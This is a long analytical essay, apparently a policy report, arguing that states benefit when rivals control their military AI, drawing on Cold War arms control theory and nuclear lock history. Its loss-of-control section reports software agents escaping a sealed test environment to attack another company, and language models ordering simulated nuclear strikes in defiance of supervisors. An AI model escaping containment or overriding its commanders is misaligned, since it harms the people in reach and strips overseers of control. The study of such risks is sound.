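# Why a state benefits when its adversary's military AI is controllable

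## What it means for a weapon to be controllable, and why a rival would care

A weapon is controllable when it acts on the orders of its lawful commanders, and only on those orders. During the Cold War, strategists argued that a state can benefit when its adversary's nuclear weapons are controllable, because an accident, theft or unauthorized launch on the adversary's side can kill people across the border or start a war that neither government wanted. Officials and researchers now apply this argument to military artificial intelligence (AI), usually to justify sharing safety methods with a rival. Most well-documented cases involve the United States because most available records are American, but the reasoning applies equally to any pair of rivals, such as India and Pakistan.

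In a hypothetical case, two states dispute a stretch of mountain border, and one keeps an armed drone over its side with instructions to fire on military vehicles that cross. One night a truck from the other army takes a wrong turn and crosses by two hundred meters. The drone's software matches the truck to its target list and fires, killing six soldiers. The drone has worked as instructed, but its commanders would have spared the truck if anyone had asked them. Their government now has a crisis it did not seek, and the other government must work out whether the attack was deliberate. Both would have been better off if the drone had checked with its operator before firing.

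In *AI and International Stability* (2021), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described this hazard on borders such as those between India and Pakistan and between China and India. It observed that human troops can work with a broad order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war," whereas an autonomous system follows its programming even where the rules no longer make sense. It added that no AI of the time could understand such an order. That judgment is outdated for large language models, which can at least interpret one, but it still applies to the simple image classifiers that cheap drones carry.

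*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines military AI as any AI system that a state's armed forces develop, operate or use. Many of these systems, such as software for recruiting and promotion, would hardly trouble a foreign government if they failed. A rival has more reason to worry about autonomous weapons, decision aids and cyber agents.

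Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its operator may not know which target it will strike, or exactly when and where. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons because a remote pilot makes the decisions, and some autonomous weapons use no AI, as Anews points out in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone with no radio link to its operators flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and its software picked a target, most likely the propane tanks at a petrol station. The drone missed, hit an apartment building and killed three people, according to the Hindustan Times report *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

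Decision aids influence people's decisions, for instance by ranking targets, but leave the attack to them. The boundary between these aids and autonomous weapons is shifting. NDTV reported in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to allow for future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring," although a Pentagon official said a human remains in the loop for critical decisions. Cyber agents are programs, now mostly built on language models, that plan and carry out break-ins to computer networks with little step-by-step direction.

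### Safety, security and use control

Leaders direct all these systems through command and control, the people, procedures and communications that carry orders to the forces and reports back. Command and control is never perfect, and nuclear engineers have long distinguished the ways it can fail. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, uses the headings safety, security and use control. The department's definitions overlap somewhat (safety covers unauthorized acts as well as accidents), but the terms are more useful when each covers a different kind of failure.

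**Safety** is protection against accidents, meaning harmful action that nobody intended. American designers must keep the chance of a premature nuclear detonation below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million for each accident, such as a plane crash or a fire. They rely largely on passive parts. A "stronglink" blocks all electrical energy until it receives a specific pattern of pulses, which lightning or a short circuit would almost never produce. A "weaklink" is a component the bomb needs in order to explode. It melts or breaks early in an accident, disabling the weapon before the stronglink fails.

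The closest equivalent in AI is a misidentified target. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, gives the example of an adaptive weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. No one can yet put a figure like one in a billion on the probability of that error. Inspectors can check a warhead with physical measurements, but Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable method for detecting an AI system's harmful behavior before it happens. If a system keeps learning after deployment, even a sound test result may no longer apply once the battlefield differs from the test range.

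Such an accident harms whoever is in range, which near a border or in a busy strait includes the other state's soldiers, sailors and civilians. If their government mistakes the accident for an attack and retaliates, it leads to further damage. Strategists call it inadvertent escalation when a conflict grows through an act not meant to widen it, or through a misreading of such an act. A rival therefore has an interest in preventing accidents whose effects cross the border and accidents that could look deliberate. It has no such interest in preventing a malfunction that wrecks only the owner's own depot, and might well welcome one if the two states were already at war.

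**Security** is protection against outsiders who would steal, seize, hack or tamper with a weapon. For warheads this means guards, sensors and barriers. With AI, a thief can also steal software without anyone noticing, because copying a drone's targeting program leaves the original in place, whereas a stolen warhead would be missing from its bunker. An outsider may also hijack a system in flight, or distort what it observes with camouflage and electronic deception. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the US Department of Defense's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, requires designers to plan for both unintended attacks and interference by unauthorized parties. It lists system safety, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in a single line, so anyone who borrows from it has to separate the aims.

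A stolen weapon endangers the thief's enemies, who may have no quarrel with the weapon's owner. Before a 2026 conference in Geneva, the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could spread to armed groups and criminal organizations. If such a group used a hijacked drone to strike a neighboring state, that state might retaliate against the drone's owner, so the owner has its own reason to prevent the theft. But a state can want its adversary's systems to be secure against terrorists and third countries while hoping to break into them itself. The computer inside the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images and the code that specified the targets, and Ukraine had no reason to wish that the Russians had encrypted it.

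**Use control** is the set of measures that stop a weapon from being used without authorization, including by the state's own personnel. The US Department of Energy's *Use Control* defines it as systems, devices or procedures that allow timely authorized use while preventing or delaying an unauthorized detonation. The best-known device is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. Procedures matter as much as devices. American rules require at least two cleared and competent people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, so that each can spot a wrong act by the other.

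The corresponding event in AI is an officer launching a drone unit without orders, or a cyber operator pointing an agent at a foreign power grid. Automation makes this easier in one respect, because a person acting alone can do more. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a swarm of more than 200 drones that it said a single soldier controlled, though no one has independently verified the claim. If each drone had needed its own pilot, any of those pilots could have refused a rogue commander's order.

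An unauthorized launch is likely to hit the rival directly, since the officer presumably aims at the enemy and the weapon works as its makers intended. It is also the hardest of these events to explain afterwards, because the government under attack sees a well-aimed strike by its adversary's forces and has little means of telling whether it was ordered. That government therefore has a strong interest in its adversary's use control, but only insofar as it prevents unauthorized attacks. Unauthorized conduct can also mean holding fire. CNAS believes that human troops' readiness to disregard guidance that no longer fits the situation helps in managing escalation, and a rival has no reason to want its opponent's soldiers, or the software that replaces them, to be more obedient in that respect.

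Each form of protection can fail while the others hold. A fire-resistant warhead can still be stolen, a well-guarded one can still be on an aircraft that crashes, and neither fireproofing nor guards will stop an insider who has the codes. A state whose rival has solved the accident problem therefore still has reason to worry about theft and rogue officers, and helping the rival with one of these dangers may not reduce the others.

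### Loss of control

AI adds the danger of loss of control, in which a system acts outside its instructions and its operators cannot promptly stop it. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) supports its case for limits on military AI with a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's software agents escaped a sealed test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Evidence closer to war comes only from simulations. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues, who gave twelve language models roles in simulated crises. Some of the models ordered nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands, and stronger reasoning did not remove the problem. The models are now several generations old and handled text with no connection to real forces, so the experiment does not show how often real systems would disobey. It does show that forbidding an action is a weaker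 safeguard than locking the system out of it.

"Loss of control" has an older meaning that causes confusion. An earlier version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons used "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" to mean seizure by outsiders, and the nuclear handbook uses the same words for lost custody of a warhead. In both uses someone else has the weapon, whereas loss of control in the AI sense may leave no one in control of it.

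That is why the event fits none of the nuclear categories neatly. It resembles an accident because no human intended it, but safety engineering deals with parts that break or misread their surroundings, and a system out of control may be competently pursuing a goal and working around obstacles. Guards and encryption do not address it because no outsider has broken in. It is most like a failure of use control, except that the weapon disobeys rather than an officer. But use control relies on codes that people hold and on colleagues who watch one another, and an AI system with network access might obtain the codes or act faster than the colleagues can follow. The shooting in the border example, by contrast, was an accident, because the drone stayed within its instructions and the instructions were bad.

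A military AI that escapes its owner's control may harm anyone it can reach. For a cyber agent, that includes foreign hospitals and ministries, whose networks it can damage without a missile or soldier crossing a border. In an ordinary crisis, the attacked government can call the other government and demand that it stop. After an escape, the owner's government may be unable to stop the system. The rival therefore has an interest in the owner's ability to shut the system down as well as its efforts to prevent an escape, and that interest lasts as long as the system keeps running.

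All these interests have the same limit, because even a perfectly controlled weapon still carries out a deliberate attack. If the drone over Zaporizhzhia had worked flawlessly, it would most likely have blown up propane tanks at a petrol station in a Ukrainian city, as the people who launched it intended. Better control by Russian commanders might have spared the three people who died of their injuries after the drone hit the apartment building, but it would not have changed the decision to attack.

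### The always/never problem

Weapon designers try to build weapons that always work when their commanders order them to and never work otherwise. *Sandia Labs documentary gives detailed history of nuclear weapons* (Stark, 2015) traces the phrase "always/never" to American policymakers after the Second World War, who had decided to rely on nuclear weapons as their main deterrent and wanted a stockpile free of accidental detonations.

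The goals conflict because almost any barrier against wrongful use can also block rightful use, as when a lock jams or a code fails to arrive. Some safety features also reduce performance. A type of explosive that resists shock and fire is heavier and bulkier than the ordinary kind, so American designers leave it out of certain warheads. US Strategic Command measures the "always" side with a figure for the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every step needed to commit a weapon, as the Nautilus Institute explains in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. A measure that improved protection against rogue crews but lowered that probability would meet resistance.

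A radio link lets an operator call off an autonomous weapon's attack, but an enemy can jam the link. Both armies in Ukraine jam radio so heavily that many remotely piloted drones fail before they arrive. A drone that flies without a link can continue under jamming, but its operator cannot recall it. Armies under this pressure have begun to give up the link. According to a Ukrainian developer cited by Homeland Security News Wire, drones that had lost communications in 2026 went on to find and attack targets with onboard AI. Under the 2023 American directive, a weapon that cannot keep to its commanders' intentions about time and place must stop or get further input from an operator. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

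A weapon's owner wants it always to work when ordered and never to do anything unintended. A rival gains from the second property but loses from the first, since a weapon that reliably follows orders is also more effective against the rival. Some measures can prevent unintended use without making the weapon more effective. A coded lock on a warhead, for example, adds nothing to its accuracy or yield. The two properties are harder to separate in target recognition, because software that reliably tells a tank from a bus will spare more buses and destroy more tanks.

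### The argument in steps

In the following argument for helping a rival control its military AI, state A is the possible helper and state B is its adversary.

1. B's military AI can cause harm that B's leaders did not order, through an accident, a theft, an unauthorized launch or a loss of control.
2. Part of that harm falls on A, directly or through escalation.
3. There are measures that make such events less likely, and A can pass them on.
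4. B will adopt these measures sooner, or apply them better, with A's help than without it.
5. The help costs A less than the harm it avoids, counting any increase in the danger from B's deliberate attacks.

Therefore A gains by helping B.

The first two premises alone support the modest conclusion that, other things being equal, A is better off when uncontrolled events in B's forces are rare. Few people dispute this. Fujimoto and Benz, following the economist Thomas Schelling, base arms control in general on the recognition that war is a non-zero-sum game, in which one side's losses need not be the other's gains. Justifying the policy of helping also requires the remaining premises, each of which is open to challenge.

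Premise 3 is weaker for AI than it was for warheads. A stronglink is a known device with a known failure rate, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that present AI safety methods cannot guarantee that advanced models will behave reliably in military settings, which would leave a state with no comparable solution to share.

B's self-interest probably produces some control over its weapons, but less than A would like, since B bears only part of the damage when they go wrong. The objection to premise 4, that B already has every reason to want weapons that obey, therefore seems only partly right. CNAS acknowledges strong bureaucratic interests in making fielded systems robust and secure, but finds that militaries arguably put safety second when they fear falling behind, and that fear of a rival's progress can push them to cut testing short. International rules do little to correct this. At the Geneva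 conference in November 2026, states agreed only to continue work on autonomous weapons for another two years, and did not adopt a binding agreement specific to them.

Premise 5 causes the most disagreement, because it depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Simple arithmetic at least shows which ones matter.

### The net gain

Let p0 be the chance, in a given year, of an uncontrolled event in B's forces if A does nothing, and p1 the chance if A helps. Let L be the loss such an event would cause to A, and C every cost of helping, spread over the same year. Then

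net gain = (p0 − p1) × L − C

L counts only A's loss, so an accident that kills hundreds of B's soldiers but has no effect on A adds nothing to it. C includes the money A spends, the secrets it gives away and any military advantage B gains from the help. If the events differ greatly in size, as a stray drone and a runaway cyber agent would, the first part of the formula needs one term for each kind of event, and C is subtracted once from their sum.

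The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the yearly chance of an uncontrolled event is 2 percent without help and 1.5 percent with it, the event would cost A $10 billion, and helping costs A $20 million a year. The reduction of half a percentage point is worth 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million a year, so A's expected net gain is $30 million a year.

That result is easily reversed. With the other figures unchanged, A loses if the help costs more than $50 million, if an event would cost A less than $4 billion, or if the help lowers the yearly chance of an event by less than 0.2 percentage points. If B would have adopted the measures anyway, p0 was already close to p1, and A's money buys little reduction in risk.

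A change in B's behavior can have the same effect. Suppose the original 2 percent came from 100 drones, each with a 0.02 percent chance of causing an event, and A's help lowered the chance per drone to 0.015 percent. Reassured, B fields 140 drones instead of 100. The total chance is now about 2.1 percent, up from the original 2 percent, and the $30 million gain becomes a $30 million loss. This is called risk compensation, which means taking more risks because a safety measure has made each risk smaller.

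The formula is most sensitive to deliberate war, which is counted in C. Under the original figures, with no additional drones, the help might make B slightly more confident in its weapons and raise the yearly chance of an intentional attack by 0.01 percentage points. If that attack would cost A $500 billion, this adds $50 million a year in expected cost, which raises C to $70 million and leaves A $20 million worse off. No intelligence service could detect a shift of one in ten thousand in a rival's willingness to attack. A government that wants to help therefore has to choose measures that plainly do little for B's fighting power, so that it can base its case on their design instead of a guess about B's intentions.

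## The arms control theorists of 1960 and 1961

In Washington in the 1950s, suggesting that the United States and the Soviet Union had common military interests was politically risky. The hunt for American communists early in the decade was a fresh memory, and the political scientist Jervis recalled in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991) that such a suggestion could sound "soft on Communism." Most people also regarded disarmament as separate from military policy, or even as its opposite.

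Around 1960 a small group of scholars brought the two together. The American journal *Daedalus* devoted its whole fall issue to their work, and the editor wrote in *Arms Control* (1960) that nobody could have assembled papers of such range and quality a year earlier. Thomas Schelling, then at Harvard, contributed *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted in 2005). In 1961 he and Morton Halperin published a short book, *Strategy and Arms Control*. The historian Gavin writes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) that it reached many members of the new Kennedy administration within weeks of the inauguration.

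Hedley Bull, an Australian working in Britain, published *The Control of the Arms Race* at about the same time. He is less well known than Schelling, partly because he wrote far from the center of the debate and in dense prose, as Arms Control Wonk's *Hedley Bull* (2012) explains. Bull defined arms control as "cooperation between antagonistic pairs of states in the military field," whether the cooperation serves only those two states or others as well. The definition does not require a treaty or a reduction in weapons, so it includes two enemies agreeing that each will build more submarines because submarines are hard to destroy in a surprise attack. Scrapping old tanks to save money does not count, because it involves no cooperation with an adversary.

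### A common interest between enemies

Schelling began by observing that a Russian gain is not always an American loss, since both countries can lose. If both want to avoid nuclear war, both gain from whatever makes it less likely, whatever else they disagree about. He thought the likelihood of war depended heavily on military technology. The weapons of his day gave an advantage to the side that struck first and left leaders very little time to decide. Since each side's weapons create these pressures for the other, each has an interest in how the other builds and commands its forces.

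He wrote that both governments wanted to reduce the advantage of striking first and to avoid a war that began in false alarm, panic, misunderstanding or "loss of control" (he was writing about forces run by people, not about software). Neither wanted a third country to drag it into a war, and both could save money by not building weapons that cancelled each other out. He made one exception, for a Soviet government that had already decided to attack and was preparing to do so, because it would not want to reduce the advantage of striking first.

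Even committed cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about some things. Jervis points out that the new claim was bolder, because it held that the superpowers had a common interest in military policy, where their conflict seemed sharpest. If the claim is right, a country's defense planners and its arms controllers want many of the same things. Schelling and Halperin wrote that nearly every objective of arms control was also an urgent objective of national military strategy.

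The theorists gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it came, and to reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it. These aims can conflict. Forces that are safer from surprise attack may cost more, as Schelling acknowledged, and a government may be more willing to start a war it expects to be less destructive. A rival's control over its own forces serves the first two aims. It makes an unintended war less likely, and if war comes, a government that can still direct its forces can order them to stop.

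This reasoning does not require the two sides to trust each other. Schelling suspected that they would find it hard to reach an understanding unless they could openly admit their distrust. He compared them to ancient despots who hated one another but exchanged hostages, drank wine from the same glass and traded spies so that each would receive authentic information. A state can believe that its enemy wants to avoid being destroyed by mistake, even if the enemy's promise to guard its weapons well is worthless.

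### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Two governments that both prefer peace can still go to war if each fears the other is about to attack. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side reacted to the other's fears, even if both calculated rationally and understood their predicament.

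A simple calculation shows where the danger comes from. Let F be the loss a state expects if it strikes first, S the larger loss it expects if its rival strikes first, and q its leaders' estimate of the chance that the rival will attack if they wait. Count peace as no loss at all. Waiting then has an expected loss of q × S, while striking first has a loss of F, so striking first looks better whenever

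q > F / S

In an invented example, a state loses 60 if it strikes first, 100 if it is struck first, and nothing if neither side attacks. Its leaders want peace, but they will attack once they put the chance of an enemy attack above 60 percent. State B's leaders start at 30 percent and put their bombers on alert as a precaution. State A's leaders notice, grow more afraid and ready their missiles. B's leaders see the missiles and raise their estimate to 50 percent. Another such round could take them past 60 percent, even though both governments still prefer peace.

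A's safety therefore depends partly on how likely B's leaders think an attack by A is, and their estimate is only as good as their information. Soviet leaders had hinted that seagulls or meteors could look like aircraft or missiles on a radar screen. If a flock of birds raises B's estimate from 10 percent to 80 percent, B may attack A even though A did nothing to cause it. A is also in danger if B's leaders cannot reach their own radar stations, or if they believe their missiles will be destroyed in fifteen minutes and they have no time to check.

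That is why Schelling could propose improving the enemy's information. He suggested that the two countries might exchange pieces of land so that each could build observation posts on the other's soil. Russians stationed at strategic points around the United States could look at whatever had alarmed Moscow and report home at once through channels their government trusted. He also saw the risk that observers who could confirm that American missiles were not being prepared for launch might learn where the missiles were, or when some of them were out of order.

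### Accidents and decisions

Popular novels of the time often described nuclear wars that began by accident. Schelling (1960) reviewed several of them in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* and objected that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident can trigger a decision, but war starts only if somebody responds by attacking. He particularly admired *Red Alert*, in which an American general tries to commit his country to a war with Russia, because its climax shows the two governments bargaining on the brink of war. The general's act makes war possible, but whether it happens depends on what the leaders do next.

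Preventing accidents is worthwhile, but a government can also change the conditions under which its rival would respond to one. After an unexplained explosion, the rival's leaders must choose between starting a war now and waiting, when a worse war might be about to reach them. Threatening terrible retaliation may not restrain them, because waiting looks terrible too. Schelling noted that if the United States could destroy Soviet forces in a first strike, this could make matters worse by giving Soviet leaders more reason to fear waiting.

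His main example was the practice of keeping some American bombers in the air at all times. He granted, for the sake of argument, that this made accidents more likely. But it also put part of the force beyond the reach of a surprise attack, so a president who received an ambiguous warning would have less need to rush. A force can therefore be less likely to cause an accidental war even if it has more accidents.

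The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 offers some support. A Soviet officer in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes, and no war followed. Jervis reports that the incident convinced President Kennedy that the situation was too dangerous to continue. It led him to look for a way out, as Schelling's account allows. But Kennedy had time to think, and the case does not show what a leader with only a few minutes would have done.

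Schelling gave little weight to the harm an accident does by itself, because he was comparing it with thermonuclear war. That harm matters more with smaller weapons. The border drone in the earlier example killed six soldiers, a loss that remains even if their government does not retaliate. Schelling's distinction between an accident and the response to it also assumes that a person decides how to respond, which would not be true of an automated response.

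### Forces that can wait

If a state loses nothing by attacking an hour later, its leaders can use the hour to find out what has happened. Schelling compared two ways of giving them that time. One is better warning from radar or satellites, which may allow missiles and bombers to leave the ground before enemy missiles arrive. But whenever the alarm sounds, leaders must choose between launching, which may start a war by mistake, and waiting, which may mean losing the force. The other way is to put missiles in hardened silos, on submarines or on mobile launchers. These depend less on warning, because enough of them should survive an attack to retaliate.

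Survivable forces help both sides. The owner can safely wait, and the rival, knowing this, has less reason to fear a hasty attack. In the calculation above, securing A's forces raises F for B, because B could no longer avoid retaliation by striking first. If F rises from 60 to 95, B's leaders need to be 95 percent sure of an attack before striking first looks better than waiting. They will also probably lower q, since A no longer has to launch its weapons quickly to save them.

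A government can therefore protect itself from a nervous rival partly by changing its own forces, without giving the rival anything. Sharing nuclear locks with the Soviet Union, an idea from the same decade, would be a bigger step because it would give the rival a safety device.

The rival still has to understand what it sees. Spending on secure silos and reliable communications raises the defense budget, which Moscow might mistake for preparation to attack. Schelling suggested that if bombers were to stay in the air, they should follow routes that plainly protected them instead of bringing them closer to their targets. He also thought such restraint worked better when both sides practiced it, because a state that expects a sudden attack is tempted to build a quick-reacting force of its own.

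Formal treaties might not be necessary. When he wrote, both countries had stopped testing nuclear weapons without a signed agreement or any right of inspection, apparently because each expected the other to resume if it did. Their bombers on patrol also seemed to stay within certain lines. He thought unwritten limits had to be simple to last. Each side can recognize a halt to all tests, but the two could easily dispute a halt that covers only tests of certain sizes at certain altitudes.

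He also wanted governments to prepare for the hours after an accident. One side could tell the other what had happened and ask it to wait until the facts were clear. If both had gone on alert, they would need to stand down together, because whichever stood down first would be vulnerable. Planning for this requires little and doesn't give the rival a better weapon.

### Fewer weapons or more secure ones

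Schelling saw a serious conflict in the popular idea of reducing the danger of accidents by having fewer weapons. With fewer weapons, less can go wrong, but a small force is easier to destroy, so its owner may feel compelled to use it quickly. The rival knows this and becomes nervous too. Budget cuts can also leave less money for communications, guards and protection against malfunction.

Schelling argued in *The strategy of conflict* that considering surprise attack could reverse the usual answer about how many missiles each side should have, because equal forces can be safer when they are larger. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country can deter an attack only if 50 of its missiles would survive, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country owns 100 missiles, an attacker can reduce them to an expected 50 by firing 100, one at each.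 If it owns 200, the attacker must fire two at each, or 400. If it owns 400, the attacker must fire three at each, or 1,200. An attacker with the same number of missiles as the defender therefore has enough in the first case but only a third of what it needs in the last.

That result depends on each missile carrying one warhead. If each carries three, an attacker with 400 missiles has the 1,200 warheads it needs, and the advantage of equal numbers disappears. Jervis names multiple warheads as one reason a first strike against the enemy's forces would almost surely be worthwhile in purely military terms, and the vulnerability of command systems as an even stronger reason. Schelling had expected this kind of reversal. He warned that a satellite that reassures both sides one year may help an attacker find targets the next.

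The theory also implies that the United States should have wanted Soviet missiles to be hard to destroy, because a state with secure forces can wait before using them. Jervis observes that the early writers rarely said this, although it followed from their logic. Secure Soviet missiles would leave American cities exposed, and a country whose cities are exposed has difficulty threatening nuclear war on behalf of an ally. The writers' reluctance shows that the common interest in secure forces was limited by the American interest in protecting allies.

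### Leaders who want an advantage

Schelling's approach became the doctrine of strategic stability, usually defined as a situation in which neither side can gain by striking first because the other could always retaliate with devastating effect. Gavin doubts that stability should be the goal of policy and argues that American leaders never fully accepted it. They had promised to defend allies in Europe against larger conventional armies, including in West Berlin, a hundred miles inside East Germany. To make that promise believable, they had to threaten to use nuclear weapons first, which was easier with some advantage over the Soviet Union. After the 1972 treaties limited missiles and missile defenses, the United States spent heavily on weapons suited to destroying Soviet forces, including the MX and Trident D-5 missiles.

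Schelling himself worked both to reduce the fear that events would get out of hand and to exploit it, though a strategist who exploits that fear cannot also want to remove it entirely. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, he advised Kennedy that any nuclear weapons used in a conflict over the city should frighten Soviet leaders by raising the risk of general war, an idea related to his "threat that leaves something to chance." Paul Nitze, a senior defense official of the period, later said he thought this would fail because if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until somebody decided to launch a full first strike.

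The theory's reading of history is also open to doubt. Gavin finds little evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or inadvertent escalation have been the main causes of modern wars. The attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the American navy, but both governments had understood for months that American demands made war very likely. Most historians now attribute the First World War to deliberate political choices, though strategists often wrote that mobilization timetables had forced it on unwilling leaders. Jervis had similarly found it hard to name a single war that both sides would have undone immediately after it started.

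He also found a gap in the calculation. The comparison between striking first and striking second leaves out how good a state expects peace to be. Let P be the loss it expects from continued peace, because its position is getting worse. The threshold then becomes

q > (F − P) / (S − P)

With the original losses of 60 and 100, and a loss of 30 from peace, the threshold for P falls from 60 percent to about 43 percent. Safer weapons do little to lower P, which depends on territory, ideology and the balance of power. The Berlin crisis supports this point. On Gavin's account, it subsided because of a political bargain in 1963, in which the United States would keep West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union would drop its demands on West Berlin. The United States still had a large nuclear advantage at the time, so stability between the two arsenals cannot explain the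 bargain.

Goldstein and Miller objected in *Accidental War* that the balance of terror relied on almost foolproof control of weapons that were growing in number and complexity. They thought that if this control was uncertain, the theory was doubtful too. Their objection is a reason to doubt deterrence, but it is also a reason to care whether a rival can control its weapons, because they expected deterrence to fail through a loss of control.

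Successful arms control could encourage leaders to provoke more confrontations if they come to believe that these cannot get out of hand, which is a form of risk compensation. Schelling and Halperin conceded that agreements that made a local war less likely to spread might make local wars more likely to begin, but they considered this an acceptable trade-off.

The best reply to these objections is that the common interest does not require peaceful leaders. Jervis accepts that aggressive states cause wars, but points out that even a highly aggressive state can end up in a war it does not want. Enemies kept some restraints during the Second World War, such as not using poison gas. A government that seeks an advantage wants to choose when to run a risk, and an unauthorized launch by either side takes that choice away. Its ambitions give it reason to oppose measures that protect the rival's missiles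 from attack, but much less reason to oppose a measure that only stops the rival's officers from launching without orders.

Few American experts expected the Soviet missile defense system, Galosh, to work, and Gavin suggests that the United States might have done better to let the Soviet Union waste money on it. The United States had reason to welcome this kind of failure, since a defense that doesn't stop missiles hurts the country relying on it. But it had reason to fear false alarms from a Soviet warning system, because those might have hurt the United States.

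This reply understates how much the historical criticism weakens the case. If leaders almost never go to war by mistake, then accidental war, the largest loss that helping a rival might prevent, is unlikely, and the expected gain from helping is smaller. The historical record is not enough to determine how much smaller. Most of the wars in it began before leaders had to decide within minutes, and there have been too few nuclear crises to estimate the chance of a rare disaster.

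The theory may also not fit rivals other than the superpowers, since other governments may fear an unintended attack less. Gavin observes that China seemed relatively relaxed until recently about facing two much larger nuclear arsenals, though Schelling's generation would have expected it to be alarmed. He is similarly cautious about AI and autonomous weapons. China and the United States may share an interest in controlling the effects of these weapons, both between the two countries and as the technology spreads to others, but he expects the weapons' characteristics to matter less than what states want to do with them.

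## Nuclear locks and the Soviet Union, 1961 to 1971

Soon after Schelling and his colleagues argued that enemies share an interest in controlling their forces, American officials had to decide how much to tell the Soviet Union about the coded locks they were about to put on nuclear weapons in Europe.

### How a permissive action link works

A permissive action link (PAL) interrupts the electrical path that arms a nuclear weapon. In a 1961 memo, the Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew described a prototype with two parts joined by a cable. The first was a connector near one of the weapon's access doors, where the crew could reach it. The second was a decoder deep inside the weapon, with a switch that kept the arming circuits disconnected until the crew entered the right code. To arm the weapon without the code, someone would have to take it apart, wire around the switch and put everything back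 in working order.

The code unlocks the weapon but does not show that an order to fire is genuine. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin 2004) explains that the card an American president carries holds a different set of codes, which prove that an order comes from the president. Bellovin, a computer scientist who never had a security clearance, pieced together much of his account from engineering papers and partly censored documents, so some details of the locks remain guesswork.

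The simplest early devices were mechanical combination locks with three or four digits. Two people could each hold half of a four-digit combination, so neither could open the lock alone. The first electromechanical version, for missiles, also took four digits, which a crew entered through a portable device that plugged into the weapon. Four digits allow 10,000 codes, so an intruder who tried one every ten seconds would run through them all in about 28 hours.

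Later versions of the lock take six or twelve digits and limit the number of tries. If a weapon with a six-digit code disabled itself after, say, ten wrong entries, an intruder guessing at random would have one chance in 100,000 of unlocking it.

A long code does little to protect a weapon if a thief can bypass the lock. Early designers tried to prevent this partly by burying the switch and, on some weapons, adding false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. From 1961, scientists at the Livermore laboratory worked on a weapon that would ruin itself if someone tampered with the lock, and by 1964 they had shown that this could work. A weapon disabled this way has to go back to the factory. Bellovin concludes that a skilled person could have bypassed the early PALs with difficulty, but that the newest type appears impossible to bypass.

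PALs provide security and use control but add little to safety, which depends on parts such as the stronglinks described earlier. They also cannot stop an officer who already has the code, so their value depends on political leaders' decisions about who receives the codes and when. President Eisenhower had given some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. He and an aide briefed John F. Kennedy on these arrangements the day before Kennedy's inauguration, according to *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020).

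### Weapons on allied soil

The locks were originally meant to keep allied forces from using American nuclear weapons without authorization. They had little to do with rogue American officers, or with the Soviet Union's control of its own weapons. In the 1950s the United States feared a Soviet armored invasion of Western Europe but was unwilling, for political reasons, to keep a large enough army there. It relied instead on nuclear weapons, including artillery shells, land mines and bombs for allied aircraft. American law reserved the decision to use them for the president, but on some bases very little prevented an allied pilot from using a working bomb without his approval.

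An American inspection team that included Agnew found one such aircraft on a runway, loaded with nuclear weapons and with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the team asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

The congressional atomic energy committee questioned whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the nuclear weapons on allied planes, according to a National Security Archive briefing reposted by OpEdNews. The briefing also describes a 1961 paper in which Marvin Stern, a Defense Department official, proposed preventing accidental or unauthorized detonation with mechanical devices and with electronic ones, which were still years away.

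Many officers opposed the locks. They resented the suggestion that the military could not be trusted, and they feared that a faulty lock would leave them with a useless weapon in a war. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, admitted that the equipment had limitations, but he expected it to give "further (and probably decisive) protection against individual psychotics" and to deter unauthorized use by troops who held the weapons during a crisis.

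In June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), a directive that ordered locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (2018), an entry in the online archive The President and the Bomb, describes it as a crash program that followed a choice among options in Wiesner's memo of the previous month.

But the program moved slowly. *Permissive link for Minuteman*, from The President and the Bomb, records that in August 1963 the Defense Department put off a decision on locks for Minuteman, its new long-range missile, until it had a feasibility report. Bellovin finds that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL in 1974, and that half the PALs in service in 1981 were still mechanical combination locks. He also repeats a well-known claim, which the Air Force has denied, that the code for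 the missiles based in the United States was once eight zeros. So when American officials began telling their Soviet counterparts about the locks, most of the American arsenal did not yet have them.

### How the idea reached Moscow

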